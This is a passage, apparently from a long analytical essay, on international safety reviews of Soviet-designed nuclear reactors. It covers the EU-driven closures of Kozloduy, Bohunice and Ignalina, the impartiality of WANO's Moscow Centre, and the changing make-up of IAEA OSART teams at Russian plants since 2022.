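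In the late 1990s closure became an issue again as part of Bulgaria's application to join the European Union. According to Hansard, a British minister told parliament in November 1999 that the European Commission was negotiating closure dates for all four units "as part of the wider EU enlargement process". That month Bulgaria signed an agreement with the Commission to close units 1 and 2 before 2003 and to settle the dates for units 3 and 4 later. CORDIS's *Bulgarian nuclear plants to modernise with community funds* describes a €212.5 million Commission loan to modernise the plant as part of an agreement on closing the older units.

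The argument was mainly about units 3 and 4. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy closure dispute parliament to debate date* reports that Bulgaria wanted to run them until 2008 and 2010, but the EU insisted on 2006 at the latest. Closure mattered greatly to Bulgaria, a poor country, because the whole plant, including two newer VVER-1000s, produced 47% of its electricity in 2002, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The country also exported power.

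### The good reports and the EU's answer

In June 2002, at Bulgaria's request, an IAEA team returned to units 3 and 4. It concluded that their design and operation now matched the level of improvements at plants of similar age. It also confirmed that the reactors, originally designed to survive only a 32-millimetre hole, could cope with "the whole spectrum" of breaks in the primary pipes. The team praised the new instruments and emergency procedures. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team found the plant had addressed every issue from the 1991 review, though it had not yet finished resolving all of them.

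The Bulgarian government immediately used the result to support its case. The energy ministry said that no technical factor limited the life of the two reactors and that it would add the IAEA's report to its papers for the accession talks, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Cronin (2002), writing in the newspaper European Voice, described hope in Sofia that the Commission would now drop the 2006 date. In its annual report, the operator, Kozloduy NPP (2002), quoted the IAEA's experts as rating the units "comparable" to operating "western units of the same vintage". The IAEA's own announcement compared them with plants of similar vintage but did not use the word "western".

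The EU's official reason for closing these units was that nobody could bring them up to internationally acceptable standards at a reasonable cost, according to a question put to the Commission in the European Parliament's *Nuclear safety* (2003). Dimitris Kourkoulas, head of the EU's diplomatic mission in Sofia, told BBC News that Bulgaria's first four units had design problems "that could not be upgraded". Common worries included the brittle vessels and the lack of a containment, according to BBC News' *Bulgaria to close nuclear reactors* (2002).

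Both sides could be right because they used different standards. The IAEA had compared the reactors with its own 1991 list and with other plants of their age. It had not certified that they matched a reactor with a full containment, and its announcement did not mention one. But the Commission was slow to explain its criteria. In 2002, members of the European Parliament submitted written questions to Günter Verheugen, the enlargement commissioner, asking whether the Commission's criteria differed from the IAEA's and, if so, who had drawn them up. In *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units*, two British members, Chichester and Van Orden (2003), complained that the 1999 agreement had rested on criteria ten years old. That was a fair point about units 3 and 4, since most of the deeper upgrade came after 1999.

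According to Nuclear Engineering International, Bulgaria's chief negotiator, Meglena Kuneva, acknowledged that the IAEA's conclusions had changed nothing in the talks and said that the mission had not covered design safety. The IAEA's announcement contradicts her second claim, since it explicitly mentions design safety.

On 26 September 2002 the Bulgarian cabinet approved a negotiating position that included closing units 3 and 4, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025). In return it got a promise of one more inspection, this time by experts from EU countries. Bulgarian officials accepted the 2006 closure date only after the EU had announced this inspection, which they expected to show that the reactors could run safely for longer, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the EU confirmed that it would insist on closure whatever the inspection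 found, Modern Power Systems reported. President Georgi Parvanov nevertheless said that Bulgaria would accept the result either way if the experts worked on "professional grounds", and he wanted the EU to accept it too, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The inspection took place in November 2003 and lasted two to four days, depending on the account. Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group, carried a Russian agency report in which the team's leader, Antonio Madonna, said the plant had met all the EU's safety recommendations. A WANO team had also reviewed the plant that year. The operator, Kozloduy NPP, wrote in its *Annual Report 2003* that WANO's experts had found "no technical nor safety issues" related to the plant's operation. WANO's own report is confidential.

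Madonna's statement carries more weight because he was speaking for the side that wanted closure, but it proved less than Bulgaria needed. The recommendations came from a working party of nuclear experts from the EU's member states. The Council of the European Union's *Peer review status report on nuclear safety in the context of enlargement* (2002) explains that the working party took the promised closures into account when it judged the candidates' answers to the recommendations. A reactor with only a few years left could therefore meet every recommendation and still fall short of what the experts would have asked of one with decades to run.

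The EU published the inspection report in 2004, according to a written question in the European Parliament (2004). Some members pressed for a change of policy, but the policy did not change. Bulgaria shut units 3 and 4 at the end of 2006 and joined the EU the next day. A year later Parvanov asked for another review, hoping to reopen them. "There is not a single survey proving the reactors are unsafe to operate," he said, according to the news story *Bulgarian leader urges European Union to allow reactors' reopening* (2008). He also conceded that Bulgaria had signed a treaty to close them.

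### Bohunice and Ignalina

Slovakia, which inherited the Bohunice plant when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, agreed to close its two VVER-440/230 reactors, known as Bohunice V1, in 2006 and 2008, and met both dates. In the mid-1990s, safety upgrades at V1 were further along than at most reactors of this type. The operator had already installed an emergency feedwater system outside the turbine hall, so that a fire in the hall could not destroy both it and the main pumps. Kola, Novovoronezh and Kozloduy were still planning such systems.

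Lithuania's Ignalina plant had two RBMKs. The EU wanted unit 1 closed before 2005 and unit 2 by 2009 at the latest, and Lithuania shut them at the end of 2004 and 2009 respectively. Here the working party openly gave a technical reason for closure, which was that it was "not technically realistic" to bring the plant to the level of safety expected within the EU, despite large improvements. It was also seriously worried that Lithuania had delayed a second, independent shutdown system for unit 2, which it considered very important to the case for running that reactor until 2009.

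The same document contains no comparable verdict on Kozloduy 3 and 4 or on Bohunice V1, and only reaffirms the importance of the closure commitments. The omission does not prove that the working party's members thought these reactors acceptable, because their job was to check whether candidates were keeping their promises. But the document does not answer Bulgaria's main argument.

*Europese Commissie reserveert 1 miljard euro voor sluiten van vier kernreactoren* (2004) reports that in September 2004 the Commission proposed about €1.05 billion for 2007 to 2013 to help Lithuania and Slovakia close four reactors. Both governments therefore had a financial incentive to close them as well as a condition to meet.

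### Kola and Metsamor

Kola 1 and 2, in the far north-west of Russia, went through the same IAEA programme as Kozloduy. Russia treated the findings as a list of repairs to make. By the mid-1990s the operator had annealed the reactor vessels, and Russian engineers were planning new reactor protection systems and a better-protected emergency feedwater supply. As at the other plants with this model, a first round of repairs cut leakage from the confinement to about a tenth of its earlier level. But Kola had no full simulator of its own control room, which delayed operator training and the introduction of new emergency procedures.

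When the two first-generation reactors at Kola reached the end of their 30-year design lives, in 2003 and 2004, the Russian regulator licensed them to continue. It extended the licences again about 15 years later. WANO teams also reviewed the plant, but no foreign body could set a closing date, because Russia was not applying to join the EU and its own regulator made the final decision.

Unlike Kozloduy, Armenia's Metsamor plant was reopened after being closed. The Soviet authorities shut its two reactors shortly after the earthquake of December 1988, although the earthquake had not damaged them. In 1993 the government of newly independent Armenia asked the IAEA to help restart them. The agency's experts had to determine whether the ground was stable, how strong an earthquake the plant should be able to withstand, and whether its buildings and equipment met that standard. According to *Programs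 to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, they got encouraging results on the first two questions, which concerned the site rather than the plant itself. Armenia restarted unit 2 in 1995 and has kept it running since. The EU pressed for closure there too, but it was not offering Armenia membership.

### Leverage or findings?

Many Bulgarians concluded that politics had closed Kozloduy and that the reviews had been for show. The comparison with Russia supports much of this. The same list of generic faults covered Kozloduy, Bohunice and Russia's Kola plant. All three plants carried out upgrades, and Bohunice was ahead of Kola on at least one of the most important. The reactors closed where the government was seeking EU membership and stayed open where it was not. Kozloduy's closed even though Bulgaria relied on that one plant for nearly half its electricity.

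Events at Kozloduy also suggest that reviewers' conclusions did not drive decisions about closure. After the worst findings, in 1991, the government promised to close two reactors but ran them for another eleven years. Reviews in 2002 and 2003 produced the best findings, but these did not delay the closure of units 3 and 4.

The prospect of EU membership got governments to close reactors, but the EU chose which closures to demand by assessing the safety of the designs. It had the same leverage over every candidate and did not use it against every reactor. Its experts examined the later VVER-440s in Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, the Czech VVER-1000s at Temelín, a Canadian design in Romania and the Krško plant in Slovenia, and asked for improvements rather than closure. They also let Bulgaria keep its two VVER-1000s. The EU demanded closure only of the VVER-440/230s and the RBMKs,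 which lacked a full containment and had worried Western officials most since the 1980s.

East Germany is a useful comparison because its reactors closed without an EU accession bargain. IAEA teams visited its four VVER-440/230s at Greifswald in 1990 to study safety incidents, but the switch to West German standards ended their operation that year. In Germany, as in the candidate countries, closure came from a body that could compel it or offer the host country enough in return, and the IAEA could do neither.

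These cases are few, and other differences between the countries may have mattered. For instance, Russia had designed the reactors and had its own industry to repair them, whereas Bulgaria relied partly on foreign loans. The reviews did not keep Kozloduy units 3 and 4 open, but the 1991 findings brought in money and gave the engineers a list to work through, which probably made people living nearby safer during the reactors' last years.

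Bulgaria kept inviting foreign reviewers even though a favourable report had not kept a reactor open. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an IAEA team came in 2021 to review plans for running Kozloduy 5 and 6 beyond their original lifetimes, and that the government later invited the agency back to check what the operator had done about the findings.

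## The WANO Moscow Centre

During the years when IAEA teams were visiting Kozloduy, other nuclear operators also reviewed the plant through the Moscow Centre of WANO, the operators' association. The centre still covers Bulgaria, as well as Russia, Armenia and Belarus. WANO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders know mainly who belongs to the centre, who has served on some of its teams and what the hosts announced afterwards.

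### The founding in Moscow

Nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign WANO's charter, aiming to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. The Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that, according to organisers, nearly all of the 150 authorities running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come. Lord Marshall, who headed Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and became WANO's first chairman, told the meeting it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

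The Cold War had divided the nuclear industry until Chernobyl, WANO's Peter Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International. According to WANO's history, the accident showed operators that they could not work solely within their own companies and countries, because an event at one plant affected every other. American utilities had reacted similarly to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* (2009).

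The founders kept governments and regulators out of the association, which made it easier to keep its exchanges confidential. But governments still owned some of the operators. The Soviet state owned its plants, and Marshall's own board was a public corporation.

The operators kept ties with the IAEA. According to Hansard (1989), a minister told the British parliament that Marshall and the agency's director general, Hans Blix, signed a memorandum on 6 June 1989, three weeks after WANO's founding, on exchanging technical reports and reviews of operating experience. IAEA's *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, a speech by the agency's head to a WANO general meeting in Paris, acknowledges that operators may sometimes see government as an "adversary meddling in your business".

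WANO divided its members among regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. It assigned them mainly by geography, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). The Moscow Centre covered Ukraine, Lithuania, Bulgaria, Armenia, Hungary and the Czech lands, so its area roughly matched the Soviet bloc and its reactors.

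This division probably made WANO easier for both sides to accept. Soviet operators could join without putting their plants under an office in the West, and reviewers could work in a familiar language on reactors they knew. The division also gave each region a good deal of control over its own reviews. WANO slides on the website of IRPA, the international radiation protection association, show each centre answering to a regional board for the quality of its work and to London for carrying out common policies.

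At first, WANO's members did not review one another. *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (Mitchell, 2019), a speech by WANO's then chairman, reports that they had agreed to share only operating experience and information about events. The first peer review took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, which had hosted an OSART team four years earlier. By 2003 WANO had carried out 200 peer reviews. That year it conducted its first reviews of new reactors before startup, at Khmelnytskyi and Rovno in Ukraine. Both kinds of review began at plants with Soviet-designed reactors outside Russia.

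### Members and teams

The Moscow Centre's largest member is Rosenergoatom, which runs all of Russia's nuclear power plants. It is a subsidiary of Rosatom, the state corporation that also builds reactors, sells fuel and repairs plants in Russia and abroad. Many of the other operators that work with the centre are Rosatom's customers. In April 2026, people from plants in India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus attended a three-day meeting on repair documents that the centre held at Novovoronezh, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). All five countries have Soviet or Russian reactors in operation or under construction.

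Operators no longer join a WANO centre based on location alone, and the type of reactor and its supplier also seem to matter. Chinese companies belong to all four centres, and the Atlanta Centre lists members in Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

The centre's teams vary widely in size and make-up. The most international one on record spent two weeks at Kursk, in western Russia. Rosatom's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes 27 experts from ten countries: Brazil, Hungary, Belarus, Armenia, Iran, Taiwan, Romania, Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic. Of these, only Russia was still running RBMKs, the type of reactor at Kursk, and Brazil, Romania and Taiwan had no Soviet-designed power reactors at all.

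Rosatom did not say how many experts came from each country. If the nine other countries sent one person each, 18 of the 27 were Russian. An OSART team could not have included any Russians.

In August 2021, the Moscow Centre sent 12 experts to Novovoronezh for two weeks to examine 12 areas of the plant's work. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they had 390 years of industry experience and 335 peer reviews between them. That averages almost 28 reviews each, far more than an engineer on loan from another plant would normally do, so some of them must have been experienced reviewers. Such reviewers may spot weaknesses faster, but they also have a longer working relationship with the plants they visit. The centre's first deputy director said the centre had held 47 events at Novovoronezh over ten years of cooperation.

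An adviser to the Moscow Centre led a team of Russian and Ukrainian specialists at the Kola plant. They spent five days there in February checking what the plant had done since a 2017 review, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia's Kola plant completes second WANO review*. One company runs every Russian nuclear plant, so any Russian on the team who worked at one was checking a branch of their own employer. The Ukrainians were more independent of the host. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in the east.

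The centre also works outside power stations. In August 2026 a team observed icebreaker crews on a simulator at Atomflot, which runs Russia's nuclear-powered ships from Murmansk. Belarusian NPP (2026) reported that one of its training instructors took part. He described the visit as a chance to gather facts and draft topics for a later mission, and said he had learned most from senior colleagues about applying WANO's criteria. A country new to nuclear power can therefore also train its staff by sending them as reviewers.

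### Do the reviewers go easy on one another?

A reviewer from a plant that depends on Rosatom for fuel or spare parts has a reason not to embarrass Rosatom's subsidiary. He also knows that colleagues from the same small group of companies will one day review his plant. He may be able to satisfy both concerns without hiding a fault, by wording a criticism softly or leaving out a marginal one.

Vasily Aksenov, the Moscow Centre's director since 2015, used to work for Rosenergoatom, the company the centre reviews most. He was chief engineer at Russia's Kalinin plant and then a deputy head of Rosenergoatom, according to WANO. Immediately before his appointment he was second in command at Rosatom's repair company. The centre advises plants as well as reviewing them. When Belarus's plant joined, Aksenov assured its representatives that they would always receive aid and support, belarus-economy.by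 reported.

Other centres have similar ties to their members. The Atlanta director is also a vice-president of INPO, and the Paris director spent most of her career at Loviisa, a Finnish plant that her centre reviews. The Moscow Centre is different because one member is much larger than the rest and its parent company supplies many of the others.

Reviewers can have close ties to their hosts at smaller plants too. In November 2025 the Moscow Centre sent a team to observe an emergency drill at Kozloduy. Kozloduy NPP's magazine, *Първа атомна* (2025), names three members: Oleksandr Rybchuk, who led the team; an adviser from Moscow; and Bozhidar Rachev, the centre's representative at Kozloduy. Rachev's post presumably gives him detailed knowledge of the plant, but it also means he has to keep working with the people he was assessing.

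The teams' public comments are uniformly favourable. At Kola the team leader praised the managers' "systematic approach" and said they were on the right track before his team had written its report. At Novovoronezh, also before the detailed report existed, the centre used the final meeting to give the plant a certificate confirming that the review had been successful and "without violations". That seems to refer to how the team conducted the review, but a casual reader could easily take it as a verdict on the reactors.

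Still, this praise is weak evidence of a soft review, because hosts everywhere tend to announce good news. In Hungary, MVM, the company that owns Paks, summarised a WANO report on its relations with the plant and said everything was in order, according to Daily News Hungary's *MVM*. Kozloduy announced that remote monitoring had confirmed the highest level of performance on every indicator, according to BTA's *Kozloduy N-plant Receives Top Marks in WANO Peer Review*. A team can also praise a plant's staff at the farewell meeting and still give them a long list of criticisms in private.

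The 2017 review at Kola appears to have produced such a list. Rosatom said the reviewers had suggested improvements in organisation and administration, operation, chemistry, engineering support, emergency preparedness, repairs, operating experience and radiation protection. These are most of the areas a WANO team examines, though the faults in each may have been trivial.

There are also good reasons to use reviewers who know the reactor. An engineer from a VVER plant will notice a valve in the wrong position, or a procedure that other plants dropped years ago, more quickly than a visitor used to American equipment. Rosatom's customers also have a strong reason to want honest reviews of Rosatom's plants, because after a serious accident at any VVER, their own governments and neighbours would immediately ask about the same design.

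Western reviewers have sometimes been present. In a speech to a Russian audience at the 65th anniversary of the Obninsk plant, Mitchell, a former chief nuclear officer of a Canadian utility, recalled visiting Kola for a peer review. He also called the Moscow Centre a leader in giving its members direct support on site, though praise given on such an occasion is weak evidence. His presence at Kola is more significant because he didn't depend on Rosatom.

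WANO's most direct check on the Moscow Centre came in February 2017, when teams from the Paris and Moscow centres reviewed the Rovno plant together. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* calls it the first cross-centre review, almost 28 years after WANO's founding. Paris reviewers could see how their Moscow colleagues collected facts and how harshly they judged what they found. But the plant was Ukrainian, so the review did not test how the Moscow Centre treats Rosenergoatom. A far better test would be for each centre to review the same Russian plant separately. If WANO has ever done this, it has not published the results.

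The suspicion that the reviews are lenient is therefore based on the reviewers' incentives. It is plausible, but outsiders cannot compare the Moscow Centre's findings with those of another centre or count how many findings Russian plants have corrected.

### Closer supervision after Fukushima

WANO itself thought its reviews needed improvement. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, it set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries, chaired by Mitchell. The commission's work led to 12 projects on subjects including emergency plans, the basics of safe design, the frequency of peer reviews, reviews of company headquarters and WANO's assessment of its own work.

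Two of the changes directly affected the Moscow Centre. WANO gave its London office considerably more oversight of the regional centres' programmes and upgraded the office's head from managing director to chief executive in 2013. It also moved to reviews every four years, which required many more people. The Paris Centre grew from 40 staff in 2010 to 157 in December 2025, partly to meet the demand for more frequent reviews, according to WANO's *Paris Centre*.

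The Moscow Centre has roughly kept to the new timetable at Kozloduy. Its team spent just over two weeks there in November and December 2021 and examined eleven areas, according to Kozloduy NPP (2021). The next main visit was due in February 2026, four years and two months later. By then a review had become a series of visits, and Kozloduy had four preliminary stages in 2025, including the emergency drill.

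Visits between reviews have also become more common. In August 2025 Moscow Centre experts spent four days at Armenia's Metsamor plant checking progress since its 2022 review and making projections for the following six months, according to Armenian NPP's *Visit of the WANO Moscow Centre Experts to the ANPP* (2025). Frequent visits make it harder for a plant to postpone repairs until the next review is near, though they cannot make a reluctant reviewer stricter.

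Prozesky said that all 12 projects were complete and had led operators to make about 6,000 safety improvements worldwide. The figure includes activities of every size and comes from the organisation that promoted them. It does not measure how much safer any plant became, and Mitchell did not break it down by region.

### Ukraine's departure

Ukrainian operators stayed in the Moscow Centre for years after Russia annexed Crimea, and engineers from the two countries continued to discuss each other's safety problems despite the armed conflict between them. Ukrainians joined reviews of Russian plants such as Kola. Staff from the closed Chernobyl plant took part in one of the centre's working meetings as late as September 2020, according to Chornobyl NPP (2020).

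But Ukraine was already arranging to leave. On 20 October 2019, at WANO's general meeting in London, the state operator Energoatom and the chairman of the Moscow Centre signed a memorandum under which the Paris Centre would carry out all of Energoatom's peer reviews from 2022. The change would have given Ukraine reviewers with no tie to Rosatom. The Paris team already knew one Ukrainian plant from the joint review at Rovno two years earlier.

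Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, before the planned handover had fully taken effect. Its troops seized the Chernobyl site, and by early March they controlled Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Petro Kotin, Energoatom's head, appealed to the Paris Centre's board to help stop what he called nuclear terrorism, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia's nuclear terrorism*. Interfax (2022) reported that Energoatom announced on 31 March that all four of its plants, with 15 reactors, now belonged to the Paris Centre. They included Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces held.

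Chernobyl, which has a separate operator, received approval for its own move on 6 July. Its managers cited the invasion and seizure of the plant and the Moscow Centre's failure to condemn Russia's actions. They called this silence "the last argument" for a complete break. They had good reason to discredit the centre, but their public explanation did not accuse it of weak reviews.

WANO's leaders tried to support the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant without splitting the association. In October 2022, at a general meeting in Prague, the governing board called for "every effort" to prevent interference with the operator's work. It also resolved to maintain "WANO unity" and to let no member's power station become isolated, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. The passages in that report address "all parties" and do not blame Russia. Earlier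 that month, President Putin had issued a decree transferring the plant to Russian control. Ukraine called the decree void.

WANO's chief executive at the time, Ingemar Engkvist, said that the association would normally have scheduled a review at Zaporizhzhia immediately. It could not do so until it was sure its people would be safe. Peer review depends on ordinary visits by colleagues, so it failed at Zaporizhzhia when the staff were working under military occupation.

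War has limited what the Paris Centre can do in the rest of Ukraine as well. According to Energoatom (2026), the South Ukraine, Rovno and Khmelnytskyi plants completed WANO-style self-evaluations at the end of 2025, and the company planned to begin regular performance monitoring there in 2026, within the limits of martial law. In a separate summary of the year, Energoatom (2026) claimed that the evaluations had confirmed a high level of operation, but an operator's favourable evaluation of itself is weaker evidence than one by even a friendly outside team. The Paris Centre has also set up a working group on VVERs with Energoatom and other European operators, so Ukrainian engineers can still exchange experience with people who run the same type of reactor.

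Some of those European operators were once in the Moscow Centre's area. In 2026 the Paris Centre's members included the operators of the Soviet-designed plants in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. WANO does not say when they joined, and it may have been well before the invasion. Paris Centre members run enough VVERs to supply experienced reviewers without Russian help.

### Russia's standing in 2026

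WANO has not expelled Russia. In 2026 Alexander Shutikov, the head of Rosenergoatom, sat on its governing board, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*. Each region has three seats. The chair of the regional board and the chief executive of the region's largest member each get one automatically, and the regional board nominates the third governor. Rosenergoatom is by far the largest operator in the Moscow Centre, so its head does not need Western members' approval to take his seat. Removing him would presumably require changing the rules or Rosenergoatom's membership. The centre's other two governors were Eduard Martirosyan, its chairman, and Zhang Yi of the Chinese company JNPC.

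Unlike WANO, the EUR Association, through which European utilities try to influence the design of future reactors, suspended Rosenergoatom's membership until further notice because of the war in Ukraine. The association could fairly easily do without Russian advice on future designs, but by suspending Rosenergoatom, WANO would have lost its means of checking on all the reactors the company runs, and a serious accident at any of them would hurt every other member.

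The other regional offices have kept in contact with Moscow. According to Armenian NPP's *WANO MC General Meeting and Governing Board Meeting in Armenia* (2023), WANO's London office sent representatives to the Moscow Centre's general meeting in Armenia in April 2023, and the board discussed the results of recent peer reviews. Armenian NPP's *Participation in WANO Meetings* describes another gathering, at which the heads of the London, Atlanta, Tokyo and Shanghai offices heard review results from the regions. WANO's managers may therefore know how Russian plants have performed since 2022, but neighbouring governments and the public do not, nor can they tell whether experts from Western plants still join the review teams that go to Russia.

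Ordinary cooperation has continued even with Bulgaria, which belongs to both the EU and NATO. Kozloduy's managers could have asked to follow the Ukrainians to the Paris Centre, but they stayed with Moscow. During the drill in November 2025, they used software to estimate how much radiation an accident would cause, while the Moscow Centre's crisis centre checked the estimates with its own calculations in real time.

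## IAEA missions at Russian plants, before and during the war in Ukraine

The IAEA publishes far more about Russian plants than WANO does. It announces the main results of its missions in press releases and has posted summaries of several reports. Russia has kept inviting IAEA teams since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the teams apparently no longer include experts from Western plants.

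Russia was slow to invite OSART missions after the Soviet Union broke up. When the IAEA (2011) announced the results of a mission to the Smolensk plant, it named only two earlier OSART missions in the Russian Federation, to Rostov in 2005 and Balakovo in 2008. It seems, then, that for more than a decade no OSART team examined how Russian staff ran their plants, although foreign experts kept studying the design of Russian reactors. The IAEA's RBMK programme, for instance, produced *Safety Assessment of Design Solutions and Proposed Improvements to Smolensk Unit 3*.

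Missions became more frequent after the Fukushima accident. In September 2011 the IAEA's member states unanimously endorsed an action plan that asked every country with nuclear plants to host an OSART mission within three years and to keep hosting them regularly. The plan put older plants first, according to the IAEA (2014). The IAEA (2015) reported that by 2015 Russia aimed to host a mission every other year, and Russia has roughly kept to that schedule.

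### The reactors Russia offered

Russia chose which reactors the IAEA reviewed, and it did not always choose the oldest. In November 2014 it invited the IAEA to Kola but offered units 3 and 4 instead of the first-generation units 1 and 2. A year later it offered unit 5 at Novovoronezh, the country's first VVER-1000, while two older reactors were still running on the same site. The team there wanted staff to take a "more rigorous and questioning approach" to radiation doses and the plant to stop relying on manual samples to monitor its water chemistry.

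Russia was more open about its RBMKs than the Soviet Union had been. In September 2011 an OSART team spent nearly three weeks at Smolensk 1, a Chernobyl-type reactor a year from the end of its design life. The plant was preparing to run it for longer, according to the IAEA's summary report. The reviewers came from WANO and eight countries, including Lithuania, which had already closed its own RBMKs.

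The reviewers' main findings were about equipment as much as management. They wanted the plant to set up a programme to prove that its safety equipment would still work in accident conditions. They also called for better cable trays and routes, more convincing tests of safety systems, and a more accurate way to measure leaks from the confinement. An operator seeking to extend a reactor's life would need all of this anyway, so the review probably came at a useful time.

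The second RBMK reviewed was Leningrad 4, near St Petersburg, in November 2017. According to the IAEA's summary, the team made seven suggestions and no recommendations, so it found nothing in the plant's practices that fell short of the agency's standards. That was a very good result for a reactor that had run since 1981, but the review didn't cover the design. The plant had also prepared thoroughly. Its director later said that his staff had been applying the OSART method to themselves since 2014, and the team noted that they had done "considerable work" before it arrived.

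Three reviewers returned to Leningrad for five days in May 2019. The IAEA (2019) reported that staff now made better use of techniques for avoiding human error and had improved control of water chemistry. The plant needed more time to control radioactive contamination and to adopt performance indicators that give early warning of trouble.

The director of the Leningrad plant told the IAEA (2017) that it was the sixth Russian plant to host an OSART mission in 12 years. Kursk, the third Russian site with RBMKs, was not among the six.

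### The head office and Kalinin

In November 2018 the IAEA reviewed the operator itself, Rosenergoatom. Only the Czech company ČEZ and France's EDF had hosted a corporate mission before, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom completes its first corporate OSART mission*. Reviewers worked at the Moscow headquarters and visited the Balakovo, Kola and Smolensk plants. Rosatom Newsletter's *Mission Complete* reports that the company prepared for three years and that the three sites represented three Russian reactor designs.

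A corporate review can find faults that a visit to a single plant would miss. The IAEA team wanted Rosenergoatom to finish implementing its severe accident programme and get better at spotting harmful trends in reports of past events. It also asked managers, in vague terms, to reinforce their expectations "to prevent significant events".

The follow-up visit in October 2021 made the phrase clearer. The IAEA (2021) announced that Rosenergoatom had fully addressed several findings but needed to do more work on two, its severe accident guidelines and its measures "to eliminate severe injuries and fatalities". The agency's 2018 release had not mentioned deaths or injuries, so people who read only that release would have missed one of the most serious problems the team found. Rosenergoatom had said in 2018 that it intended to publish the full report. The IAEA's mission calendar has no report to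 download for the follow-up.

The follow-up team considered the problems with how Rosenergoatom learned from past events solved. Ten days after that team finished, another arrived at the Kalinin plant, north-west of Moscow. It found that the plant's guidance did not always lead staff to the real cause of a significant event or to a remedy that would stop it from recurring, according to the IAEA's summary of the mission. Both findings can be right, since the company may have improved its central analysis of minor events while one plant still investigated serious ones badly. But a "resolved" finding at headquarters may be weak evidence about the plants.

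The Kalinin team, which visited three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, made one recommendation and seven suggestions. Judging by the wording of the IAEA's release (2021), the recommendation concerned past events. The suggestions included better preventive maintenance and clearer equipment labels. The plant asked for a follow-up visit in about 18 months.

### Who came after February 2022

Russia hosted its next OSART mission in November 2023, at unit 4 of the Beloyarsk plant in the Urals. The unit is a BN-800, a fast reactor without the water or graphite that slows neutrons in other types. No OSART team had reviewed a BN-800 before. The IAEA (2023) suggested that the plant extend its accident planning to the full range of extreme external hazards and to every place on the site that holds fuel. It also wanted operators to notice more defects on their rounds.

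In January 2025 a team reviewed units 4 and 6 at Novovoronezh. Unit 4 was one of the first-generation reactors that the IAEA had examined in 1991, and Russia had not offered any of them for an OSART mission since. Unit 6 is a VVER-1200, a much newer model. The IAEA (2025) suggested better maintenance, more consistent use of techniques for avoiding human error, and better reporting of worn or faulty equipment. Reviewers had found similar weaknesses at Leningrad and Beloyarsk. Such weaknesses may be common at plants everywhere, but one company runs all three of these plants, so they also suggest that lessons from one site were slow to reach the others.

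The make-up of the teams had changed more than the findings. The IAEA's releases and summaries give these countries for the outside experts:

| Mission | Countries of the outside experts |
|---|---|
| Smolensk 1, 2011 | China, India, Lithuania, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Kola 3 and 4, 2014 | Belgium, Bulgaria, China, Czech Republic, Slovakia, South Africa, United Kingdom |
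| Leningrad 4, 2017 | Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Czech Republic, France, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden |
| Rosenergoatom, 2018 | Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa |
| Kalinin, 2021 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Beloyarsk 4, 2023 | Armenia, Belarus, China, Iran |
| Novovoronezh 4 and 6, 2025 | Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran, South Africa |

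All four countries on the Beloyarsk team run reactors of Soviet or Russian design. At Novovoronezh, only Brazil and South Africa do not.

The wartime teams look more Western in other accounts. World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds commitment to safety at Russian fast reactor* adds France, Slovakia and the United Kingdom to the countries represented at Beloyarsk. AtomMedia's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP*, a press release from the operator, adds Argentina, France and the United Kingdom for Novovoronezh. These lists probably include the nationalities of the IAEA's own staff, four of whom took part in each mission.

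The follow-up visit to Beloyarsk in August 2025 supports this. The three specialists came from the United Kingdom, France and Armenia, according to Interfax's *IAEA conducts verification inspection of Beloyarsk NPP as part of OSART* (2025). But the British member, John Duguid, was a senior safety officer at the IAEA, according to AtomMedia's *IAEA Representatives Completed a Follow-Up Visit to Beloyarsk NPP*. Earlier follow-up teams in Russia had two IAEA officials and one outside expert. If this team did too, the outside expert was probably the Armenian member.

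The visit lasted three days, compared with five at Leningrad and Rosenergoatom. The team looked at new markings in the diesel generator room, walked round the switchgear with an electrician and read revised documents. Duguid said the plant had taken the five comments "very seriously and professionally". This account comes from the plant's press service, which did not give a rating for each finding or say what had happened to the wider accident planning.

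The IAEA does not explain in its releases why the Western experts stopped coming. Their employers may have refused to send them, or the agency may not have asked. The milder results since 2022 do not prove that the new reviewers are more lenient, because the Leningrad team, which had members from Belgium, Canada, France and Sweden, made no recommendations either.

The change in scope is clearer. At Smolensk, Kola, Novovoronezh, Leningrad and Kalinin, teams had examined how staff learned from past events. That topic is missing from the lists of areas reviewed in 2023 and 2025, although it had produced a recommendation at Kalinin, apparently the only one there. Fewer outside experts may be the reason, since Beloyarsk had six and Kalinin eight. But the host helps set the scope, and a follow-up on this topic at other plants would have been valuable.

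### The regulator's review in 2026

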